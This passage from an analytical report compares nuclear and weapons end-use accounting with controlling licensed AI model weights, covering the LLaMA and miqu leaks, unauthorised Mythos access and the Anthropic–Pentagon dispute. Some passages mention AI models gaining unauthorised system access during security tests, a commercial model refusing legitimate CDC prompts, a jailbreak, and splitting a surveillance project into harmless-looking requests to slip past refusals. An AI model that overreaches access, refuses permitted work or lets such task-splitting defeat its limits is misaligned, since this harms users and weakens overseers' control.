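The agencies called GAO's proposed inventories impractical and unwarranted, and said that demanding access rights could damage sensitive relationships. Energy Department officials thought the best measure of success was that nobody had stolen American material from a foreign site since the 1970s, when two low-enriched fuel rods disappeared. GAO replied that reported thefts are a poor measure when the owner lacks a good inventory. GAO's argument was stronger, because without a good inventory a theft can go unnoticed and unreported.

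The agencies' practical objection was stronger. The agreements were reciprocal, so if Australia had to report on the few facilities where it held American material, the United States would have to report on hundreds that held Australian material. But Australia, which accounted for about 13 percent of the world's uranium exports, already compared records with every partner each year.

Progress after 2011 was slow. *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015) reported GAO's finding that American teams had not visited the 11 sites in more than 20 years, although the sites held over 3,500 kg of highly enriched uranium. GAO later noted that the agencies still had no inventory of American plutonium overseas.

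### Counting missiles in Ukraine

Missiles should be easier to audit than plutonium, because each one has a serial number. American law requires the government to monitor the arms it transfers, and the most sensitive types get "enhanced end-use monitoring", in which officials assess the recipient's storage sites and check every item by serial number. The first check is due within 90 days of the item's entry in a database, and later checks are due once a year. An item whose check is overdue is called "delinquent", though it may still be safely in storage.

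Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 severely strained this system. The American embassy in Kyiv closed just as thousands of Javelin and Stinger missiles, night-vision devices and other monitored items began to arrive. In October 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department could not follow its own monitoring policy because it had so few people in the country (Federal Times, 2024).

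The inspector general's office (DoD OIG) reported two years later, in its *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024), that 60 percent of the monitored items were delinquent in June 2023. Those items were worth $1 billion, out of a total of $1.69 billion. By the end of May 2024, 12 percent were delinquent, worth $200 million out of $2.61 billion.

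The main reason was that Ukrainian forces had started counting the weapons themselves and sending in quarterly reports. American officials compared these with the database and corrected both. But part of the improvement came from moving missiles to an inactive list once Ukraine reported them as fired, after which they no longer counted as delinquent. Two-thirds of the items still delinquent in April 2024 had arrived in 2022, and nobody had ever inventoried 91 percent of those. The inspector general thought that Ukrainian troops had probably fired many of them.

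Nobody can inspect a missile that has exploded, so a record that one was fired depends largely on the user's word. Ukraine reported 421 items as lost, destroyed or expended that later turned up in its own stocks. That looks like ordinary wartime confusion, but the same kind of entry could hide the sale of a missile.

Records were much worse for weapons that came through another country. When the American military services sent serial numbers ahead of a shipment, 137 of 141 sampled items were in the database within 45 days. But of 175 sampled items that other governments had passed on with American consent, 52 had no inventory data. Only one of the 50 Stinger missiles in that sample had a recorded initial check. In nine of 13 donor countries, the American office that was responsible for the records said it had no part in the decision to transfer. A developer that sells through resellers could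 lose track of its customers in a similar way.

Other official reviews are mixed. DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Management Advisory* (2024) concluded that the American office in Kyiv could do its monitoring in peacetime conditions, which Ukraine did not have. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026), which covers April to June 2026, relays a statement from the American military command in Europe that the Pentagon had found no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse. That definition of diversion excludes weapons captured in battle, even though the enemy then has them.

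The Pentagon's records of American arms in Israel got worse over a similar period. As at the NATO alert bases, American oversight was weakest when the weapons were closest to use. An audit reported in Defense News (Noury, 2025) found that the department had records for 44 percent of the specially monitored items in Israel in November 2024, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza. The auditors blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions.

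Serial numbers were thus necessary, but somebody also had to record them before shipment and read them again on arrival. If the supplier had no staff there, the recipient did the reading. GAO's nuclear cases show that the supplier also needs to secure a right of entry before delivery, since the recipient has little reason to grant one afterwards.

A supplier also needs a penalty that it is willing to use. The United States had never exercised its right to take nuclear material back. It had more success when a partner wanted more material. Twice after 2000, a country applied for additional highly enriched uranium, and an American team then visited the sites involved. A developer has similar leverage when a customer wants the next version of a model, but very little when the customer is satisfied with the version it has.

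### When the missing item is a copy

The balance equation would not detect that a model's weights had been copied. If a licensee starts the year with one copy, receives none, ships none and ends with one, the result is zero, even if an administrator made fifty copies in March. Nuclear accountancy works because uranium has to leave one place to arrive in another, but copying a file leaves the original in place.

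The nearest equivalent of a serial number for a file is a hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. Every exact copy has the same hash, so a match confirms that the licensee's file is intact but doesn't show how many other copies exist. A right of return is just as weak, because a customer can hand back a file and keep a copy, which a country can't do with nuclear fuel.

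An auditor would instead have to look for traces of copying, starting with the access logs, which record which account read the weights file and when. Servers read the whole file whenever they load the model, so the auditor would match each read with a restart or a planned installation and investigate the rest. This could catch a rogue employee, but it could catch the licensee's management only if the logs went straight to storage that management could not edit.

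An auditor can still count hardware. Servers and disks have serial numbers, and the balance equation works for them. The number of disks at the start, plus purchases, minus disposals, should equal the number at the end, so a missing disk would show up. But an employee could bring in a personal drive, copy the weights and take the drive home without changing the count, so the site would also need sealed ports or searches at the door.

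An auditor can also balance outgoing traffic, in bytes. If a site with the 1-terabyte model from the first section sends out 100 terabytes a month and the licensee can explain 99 percent of it, the unexplained 1 terabyte could contain the entire model. The plutonium plant has the same problem, since a small error on a large flow hides a significant quantity. If the site sent out only 1 terabyte a month, the unexplained 1 percent would be 10 gigabytes, and a thief who stayed within it would need more than eight years to take the model (less with compression). A tight limit on outgoing data would therefore make the audit far more sensitive. An air-gapped network has no outside traffic to measure, so the auditor can check only the disks and the people.

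Audits of model weights would also need to detect breaches faster than nuclear audits do. The IAEA can allow a month to detect missing material because building a bomb takes time even with the material in hand, but a stolen model can be running the same day. A yearly audit announced in advance, as in the licences described earlier, would at best discover an old breach. To detect one sooner, the developer would need continuous monitoring inside the licensee's premises, and many customers chose to hold the weights themselves to avoid being watched.

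### The argument over nuclear precedents

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that the nuclear comparison misleads more than it helps. They point out that reactors, fuel and centrifuges are relatively easy to notice when they cross a border, but very little can stop a model spreading once its developer releases it openly. They also argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, because a power station can run without bomb-grade enrichment or reprocessing, whereas a model that helps to design drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent. They would prefer governments to agree on limits to AI use and require companies to assess risks before deployment.

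Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and came to a more favourable view of the analogy. She accepts that the two technologies differ greatly, but argues that much of the analogy's value does not depend on similarity, since nuclear history supplies concepts and warnings and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She also considers it useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

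The critics are right that the balance equation, the core of nuclear accountancy, cannot detect a copied file. Their point about open release applies less well to a licensed model, because the developer knows its licensees and has a contract with each. In that respect, licensed weights resemble exported uranium, at least until the first copy leaks.

Hatz's case for cautionary lessons is also persuasive here because most of the failures in these audits had little to do with the physics of uranium or missiles. Officials lacked a right of entry, did not ask for inventories they were owed, or had too few people to count what they had sent. A developer could make all of these mistakes with weights and would be less likely to notice the result.

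There is more agreement about computer chips. Klyman and Piliero think governments can control access to the advanced chips used for training because few countries make them. Hatz describes several proposals to treat those chips much as nuclear policy treats bomb material. Inspectors can count chips because they are physical objects, but counting them would do less to stop someone who already has a stolen model, since running a model takes far less hardware than training one.

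## Cases in which shared models escaped their terms

An auditor who counts files and disks is unlikely to notice a copied model, so the public learns about leaks mostly from copies that surface online or from people who talk to reporters. Three cases have enough detail to compare: Meta's LLaMA in 2023, a Mistral model known as "miqu" in 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The weights of LLaMA and miqu ended up on the open internet. Outsiders reportedly used Mythos Preview, but there is no report that they obtained its weights.

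### LLaMA, 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered four language models called LLaMA to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. Researchers had to request access and agree to a licence that ruled out commercial use, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The models were good for their time and beat OpenAI's older GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in one set of tests.

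Approved researchers received the weights themselves, so the safeguards were Meta's vetting and the researchers' promise. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal later complained to Meta that the vetting seemed minimal. Stricter vetting might have kept out some careless applicants, but everyone who passed would still have had a readable file. The four models had 118 billion weights in total, or 236 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The 10-gigabit link from the first section could carry that in a little over three minutes.

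About a week after Meta began sharing the model with researchers under these terms, someone on 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link to the entire package on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. The leak was public from the start, so Meta did not have to detect it. When Vice asked about the leak, Meta did not deny it and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. Futurism's *Loose Lips* reasoned that the leaker was most likely someone with early access, since Meta had not released the model to anyone else. That guess is sensible, but it does not identify a person or an institution.

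Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where programmers share code and models, and Meta filed takedown requests. Such a request can remove a copy from one website but not from people's own disks, and BitTorrent has no central copy to remove. In a June letter, summarised in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After ‘Leak’* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), the senators described LLaMA as "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". By then, most of the people running the model had never signed Meta's licence.

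### Miqu, 2024

The Mistral model that leaked was one the company had given to a few selected customers. Mistral wanted to start working with them quickly, so it trained the model on top of Llama 2, a later Meta model. After the leak, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the company had distributed the model "quite openly". He did not describe the contract terms, but he mentioned one technical safeguard, a watermark in the leaked copy.

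Mistral finished the main training of the leaked model on the day it released a smaller one, Mistral 7B, in late September 2023. The leaked files appeared on Hugging Face around 28 January 2024, so customers had their copies for at most four months before the leak.

A user called "Miqu Dev" had posted the files under the name "miqu-1-70b", and an anonymous 4chan user linked to them the same day. According to VentureBeat, people noticed that the model performed unusually well and expected prompts in the same format as Mistral's models. A machine learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase wondered publicly whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantizing a model rounds its weights to shorter numbers so that it runs on cheaper computers. Within days Mensch confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked the model.

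The watermark may have helped Mistral trace the leak. If each customer's copy carried a different hidden mark, often called a fingerprint, Mistral could have matched the leaked files to one customer. But Mensch did not say whether the marks differed or whether Mistral had used them, and with only a few customers, the company might have found the source by asking. The watermark did not stop the employee, who may not have known about it.

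Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but he didn't publicly demand that the files come down. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company seemed to have no plans to remove them. Mistral could presumably have pursued the customer for breach of contract. It also had less to lose than most developers would, because by its own account it had made good progress since training the model. Even so, the four-month-old model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest openly published model, in most of users' early comparisons.

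Another user had meanwhile posted a version converted back to the unquantized format. The conversion changed the file's hash, so a search for files matching the hash of the copy Mistral supplied would miss it. A watermark could identify the new version only if it survived the conversion.

### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give a limited group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their products before attackers had similar tools. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, reports that there were 40 companies in the group, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. They could use the hosted model but did not receive its weights.

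Partners also had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In a letter included in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, Congressman Josh Gottheimer objected that the agreement stopped partners from telling other organisations about the flaws they found. The most important safeguard, though, was limiting access to a small number of users. In its *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026, Anthropic wrote that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models. It had therefore not released them to the public.

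On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced, despite the short list of authorized users. The report relied on an anonymous source, who provided screenshots and a live demonstration. One member of the group reportedly had access through contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. The group combined this access with information about Anthropic's practices that had leaked in an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that produces training data.

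David Lindner, a security executive at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. His general point is reasonable, but it does not fit this incident very well because the access came through a contractor. Anthropic could have chosen its 40 partners perfectly and still had the same problem.

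According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and Bloomberg's source claimed the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Hart (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*, adds that the group avoided security work partly because such work might have alerted the company.

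The day after Bloomberg's report, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating possible unauthorised access through a third-party vendor's environment. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company said it had detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems. Anthropic thus confirmed the inquiry, but not every detail of the source's account. Its update of 22 May reports thousands of software flaws the model had helped find, but doesn't mention the incident or the result of the investigation.

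Hart criticises Anthropic for not detecting the group on its own. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told him that the company can log and track how people use its models, which should have made an intruder easier to spot among so few authorised users. The criticism seems fair, since the group reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks before a journalist revealed its access, although its members deliberately avoided attracting attention. A developer that hosts its own model has the records it needs to detect misuse, but it still has to check them for the right signs.

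Lindner said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026) asks why anyone should assume that Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies had not done the same. The ease of the breach makes such access more plausible, but neither commentator offers evidence that it happened.

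### What each developer could still do

The table applies the five powers to each developer's position after the breach became public.

| Power | LLaMA | Miqu | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent further copying | No | No | Yes, if the weights stayed with Anthropic, as reported |
| Limit use | Licence text only | Licence text only | Yes |
| See use | No | No | Yes, through its own logs |
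| Withdraw use | Only from websites that accept a takedown request | Only from websites that accept a takedown request | Yes |
| Trace and penalise | An approved recipient was the likely source | Traced to a customer's employee | Traced to a vendor's environment, according to the report under investigation |

Anthropic could cut off the group's access only after it knew the group had it. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, wrote on 23 April that the group still had access. However, a developer can act very quickly once it decides to. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign nationals. Officials were worried about a jailbreak (a way to get round a model's restrictions) that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a person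 familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model. Anthropic disabled both models for every user.

Meta could not have done that to LLaMA in 90 minutes or in a year. But the episode also shows how crude withdrawal can be. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company said that it had no option but to cut everyone off. It could switch the models off more easily than it could limit them to Americans. (The shutdown was not permanent, since Fable 5 is one of the models on Amazon Bedrock described in the first section.)

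A British member of parliament, Al Carns, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it was shut down. Politicians in France and Britain took the shutdown as a reason to depend less on foreign models. Each time a developer withdraws a hosted model, it gives customers another reason to refuse hosted models. A licensee's obvious protection against another shutdown is to hold a copy of the weights, which would put the developer in the position that Meta and Mistral were in.

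Even after a developer closes a group's account, the group could keep the answers it collected during two weeks of access, including any security flaws the model had found, and use them to train another model (distillation). A few people building test websites would not get far with distillation, but a well-funded group might. A developer can revoke access more easily than it can recover weights, but the effects of that access may be no easier to undo.

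### Contractors as a weak point

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents that year in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the tests, and a misconfiguration in a contractor's test environment let the models reach the internet. Nobody took the weights or used the models without permission, so this was not a leak, but it shows that a developer can keep custody of a model and still depend on another company's settings to limit what the model does.

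The breach at Mercor leaked information rather than a model. According to Bloomberg, it contributed to the Mythos incident because a detail from one supplier, harmless on its own, became useful when combined with access at another. Separate security reviews of the two suppliers could easily miss this kind of risk.

Nolan also relays a claim from unnamed sources that the US government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the Fable 5 jailbreak. Nolan's report gave no evidence for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. Even if the claim were true, it would not belong among these cases, because the group would have misused a hosted model, and neither the weights nor a licensee's copy would have escaped.

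### The missing denominator

It is tempting to conclude from LLaMA and miqu that weights leak whenever a developer shares them. But nobody has published a count of the licensed deployments that held, so the two leaks cannot be turned into a rate. The calculation would be:

leak rate = known leaks ÷ (number of deployments × share of leaks that come to light)

The case reports are equally consistent with leak rates that differ by a factor of fifty, as two hypothetical scenarios show. If developers had made 1,000 deployments of this kind and every leak became public, two leaks would mean a rate of 0.2 percent. If they had made only 100 deployments and one leak in five became public, the same two cases would imply ten actual leaks and a rate of 10 percent.

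The share of leaks that come to light is probably the harder number to find. The LLaMA and miqu leaks became known because someone wanted others to have the models and posted them where thousands of people would look. An employee who sold a copy privately, or a company that kept running a model after its licence ended, would have good reason to hide it. The known cases therefore overrepresent public leaks. They include no confirmed case of a licensee's management or government deliberately breaking the terms, which could mean that such breaches are rare or that they are well hidden.

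Lindner's argument about numbers has the same difficulty. If each person with access has a chance *p* of leaking a model, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people leaks it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 10,000, the risk is about 0.5 percent with 50 people and about 39 percent with 5,000. This is a good reason to give few people access. But nobody knows the real value of *p*, and it surely differs between a volunteer tester and a bank employee who would lose their career over a leak.

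Three failures also cannot show which safeguards work. Miqu leaked despite its watermark, but watermarks may have deterred other customers from leaking their copies. Finding out would require comparing similar deployments with and without the safeguard, including those where nothing went wrong. Developers already know how many customers hold their weights, and they could publish that number along with the number of suspected breaches and how they learned of each one.

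## Models running on a customer's own closed network

Leaks from classified government networks are the least likely to become public, since the customer keeps even its use of the model secret and the developer may have no access to the network. However, there are public records of two American deployments. In 2025, OpenAI supplied a model for a supercomputer at a nuclear weapons laboratory. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made both sides tell the courts what a developer can still do after handing over a model.

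### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would deploy the model with Microsoft, and researchers at Los Alamos would share it with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories. Venado then moved to a classified network. On 28 August Los Alamos (2025) announced that the machine was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research, which would include studies of how plutonium ages.

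An essay from the following spring, *Classified frontier* (2026), reports that the weights arrived on drives, carried by hand in cases, because Venado's network is air-gapped and could not download them. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory mentioned this when they announced the project, so the report is plausible but not established. If it is right, somebody had to guard the drives on the journey and account for them afterwards.

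For the laboratories' work on nuclear security, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances. The review lets OpenAI object to a project before it starts, but only if the laboratory submits it. The announcements don't describe any technical limit on use, any way for OpenAI to learn of unsubmitted projects, or what will happen to the weights when the agreement ends. The weights may be safer from theft at a national weapons laboratory than at many companies, because the laboratory is used to guarding secrets and its staff have careers to lose. But nothing OpenAI has announced would stop the laboratory's management, or the government above it, from using the model however it wanted.

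### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of versions made for national security customers, on platforms belonging to Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. These facts were undisputed in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which decided one of the two lawsuits that followed.

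The usage policy for Claude Gov was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. According to Anthropic, the Pentagon didn't object to these limits when it started using the model.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance laws did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract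 for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. A commercial customer such as a bank could not threaten to have its supplier's terms removed by law. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March.

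### The alleged veto

The Pentagon's case rested on a memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic was trying to use its terms to gain an "operational veto" over military operations. He also claimed that the company could disable Claude, or secretly alter it, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

Anthropic denied this in sworn statements in March and at greater length in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court on 22 April. According to the brief, once a model is running inside a secure government system, Anthropic has "no back door or remote kill switch", and its staff cannot log in to change the model or turn it off. The model stays as it was on delivery, and Anthropic cannot send it changes that the Pentagon has not approved. Cleared Anthropic engineers can work on a deployed model only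 if the Pentagon admits them and supervises the work.

By August the Pentagon's lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into the classified systems, and the California court found it undisputed that the company had no such access. Anthropic's word alone would be weak evidence, because the company had a reason to play down its control, but the Pentagon controlled access to the systems and had strong reason to find a back door. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

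### The five powers after handover

Anthropic has no access to the machines, so it could not stop anyone who can read the weights from copying them. The network's isolation and its guards do not protect the weights from the Pentagon's leadership, which commands the guards.

**Limits on use.** The California court described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technologically.

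**Monitoring use.** Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports that the military used Claude, through Anthropic's partner Palantir, in the operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An unnamed official said that an Anthropic executive later asked a Palantir executive whether the raid had involved Claude. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with partners beyond routine technical matters. If the official was right, Anthropic had to ask because it could not see for itself how Claude had been used.

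The scores suggest a modest improvement. A contract could entitle the developer to a periodic count of high-risk prompts, but not to the prompts themselves. The Pentagon might still refuse, since even a count could show when an operation was under way. The Pentagon would also control the machine that did the counting.

Anthropic could switch off its hosted models in June 2026, but it had no comparable power over Claude Gov. When relations with the Pentagon broke down, Hegseth told the company to keep providing its services for up to six months while the department moved to other suppliers. Amodei had already offered to help with an orderly removal, but the Pentagon set the timetable.

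**Tracing and penalising a breach.** Anthropic would probably learn of a forbidden use only from a journalist or a whistleblower. It could then end the contract or sue the Pentagon, which can classify the evidence. In this dispute, the Pentagon instead penalised Anthropic by cancelling their $200 million agreement and barring Pentagon contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

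### Restrictions in the model and restrictions on paper

The California court described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow certain values, and the results of that training are in the weights. Separate safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes block it. Customers also agree to the usage policy. When Claude Gov is installed on a classified network, the effects of the training remain, but the only safeguard left in the second layer is the monitor that just keeps scores. The usage policy still depends on the customer keeping its promise to follow it.

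A trained restriction therefore works without a connection, and without anyone at Anthropic deciding to apply it. It can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Claude Gov has different restrictions partly because a standard model may refuse to handle classified material.

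Training is a poor way to enforce the two limits that Anthropic cared about most, because a model can respond only to what it is given. Claude might refuse a request to compile a file on every member of a protest group. If the customer split the same project into ten thousand requests, each to summarise a page of text, Claude would have little reason to refuse any of them. It also can't verify a statement that a human officer will approve each strike. Both limits depend on the purpose and scale of the work, which are often known only to the customer. Anyone who can read the weights can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, as the first section explained.

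The written policy can describe the forbidden uses far better than training can, because it can cover purpose and scale. But on a closed network, it works only if the customer chooses to follow it.

### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| Date (2026) | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Blocked the first designation and the wider government ban while the case continued |
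| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Declined to suspend the second designation, but sped up the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Gave Anthropic final judgment on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

In August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. It also held that Anthropic did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The judge pointed out that the Pentagon kept negotiating after it announced the ban. Michael had written to Amodei, "we are very close here".

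The Pentagon reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 3 June, and Anthropic filed a second petition, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026). The court decided the two petitions together. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude, in the statute's sense, when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The company's motives did not matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" that it acted with "noble intentions".

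Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

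The two judgments conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The courts applied different definitions, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. As reported, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear what Anthropic might train into Claude's design, a concern that does not depend on a kill switch.

On a closed network, only a restriction in the weights works without the customer's help, and the Washington court counted that kind of restriction as manipulation. The statute does not require the Pentagon to exclude every supplier that trains its model to refuse things, which would exclude nearly all of them. But while the ruling stands, a supplier that builds in an effective limit risks exclusion if the Pentagon disagrees with the limit.

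### Control over the next version

Anthropic says in its brief that, in practice, it can influence its models only before the Pentagon deploys them. Each new version gives the company another chance to do so. A model that isn't updated falls behind newer ones, and a customer that wants an improvement has to return to the developer, who can then change the terms, train the new version differently or refuse to supply it.

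This leverage survived even the ban, and the Pentagon was in much the same position as the countries that applied for more American uranium. In April, according to Axios' *Anthropic*, a report on the appeal brief, the heads of government agencies were trying to work out how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model to protect their systems from cyber attacks. The California court found that by August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in "an array of sensitive contexts", while its lawyers still defended the designation.

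But a customer planning surveillance may find last year's model good enough. The developer's leverage also depends on its lead over competitors. The official who spoke to Axios in February admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Later that month, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from.

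The customer can protect itself by testing the model. According to Anthropic, the government examines every version before deployment and can test any aspect of its behaviour. Such tests should reveal a model that openly refuses military work, but they are less likely to reveal a fault that appears only in rare circumstances, because nobody can try every prompt. This makes the Pentagon's worry about a supplier's influence over training more reasonable than its original claim about a back door, although the same worry applies to every supplier.

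### The terms OpenAI published

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses that the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. Yet the contract allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to allow.

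OpenAI argues that its limits are more enforceable than Anthropic's because of how it delivers the model. The deployment is "cloud-only", so the model does not run on edge devices, meaning equipment in the field. OpenAI runs its own safety software around the model, including classifiers (programs that check for forbidden uses), and can update them. OpenAI engineers with security clearances will help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". If the government breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract.

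If this works as described, OpenAI can see and limit use on a classified system to a degree that Anthropic could not. But the evidence is much weaker than the evidence about Claude Gov, because it comes from OpenAI's own announcement and no opponent has tested it in court. The announcement does not explain who operates the cloud, whether any records leave the classified network, or whether OpenAI could stop the service by itself. A right to end the contract would not give OpenAI the technical means to shut the service off. Control of the classifiers might come close, since a classifier set to block everything would stop the service, but the Pentagon could presumably object to such an update, or remove the classifier if it controls the machines.

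Cleared staff would be a real improvement on having no view, and they might notice a forbidden project that a classifier missed. But they would presumably be barred from describing what they saw to colleagues without clearances. The Pentagon would also have some say over who does the monitoring, because it can grant or withdraw those clearances.

The contract's wording also leaves gaps. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes Department policy. OpenAI replies that the contract fixes the rules as they stood when it was signed. The published extract dates one Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, but elsewhere it refers only to "applicable" laws and directives, so it is less clear whether those are fixed too. On 2 March the parties added that the system "shall not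 be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, even with personal data bought from companies. The word "intentionally" could still leave room for surveillance that the government called incidental. The Pentagon also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

OpenAI also claims that a cloud-only model cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need the model on board. That is convincing for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less so for a system in which a model in a data centre selects the targets and a simpler program on the drone does the rest.

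OpenAI's reasoning implies that its limits should be harder to enforce at Los Alamos, where the model runs on the government's own supercomputer. OpenAI's terms appear to give it more power to interfere during an operation than Anthropic ever had, yet the Pentagon accepted them while accusing Anthropic of seeking a veto. The Pentagon had less reason to expect OpenAI to interfere, because OpenAI had agreed to all lawful uses. The California court's explanation was that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, and both explanations could be partly true.

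### Withdrawal and reliability

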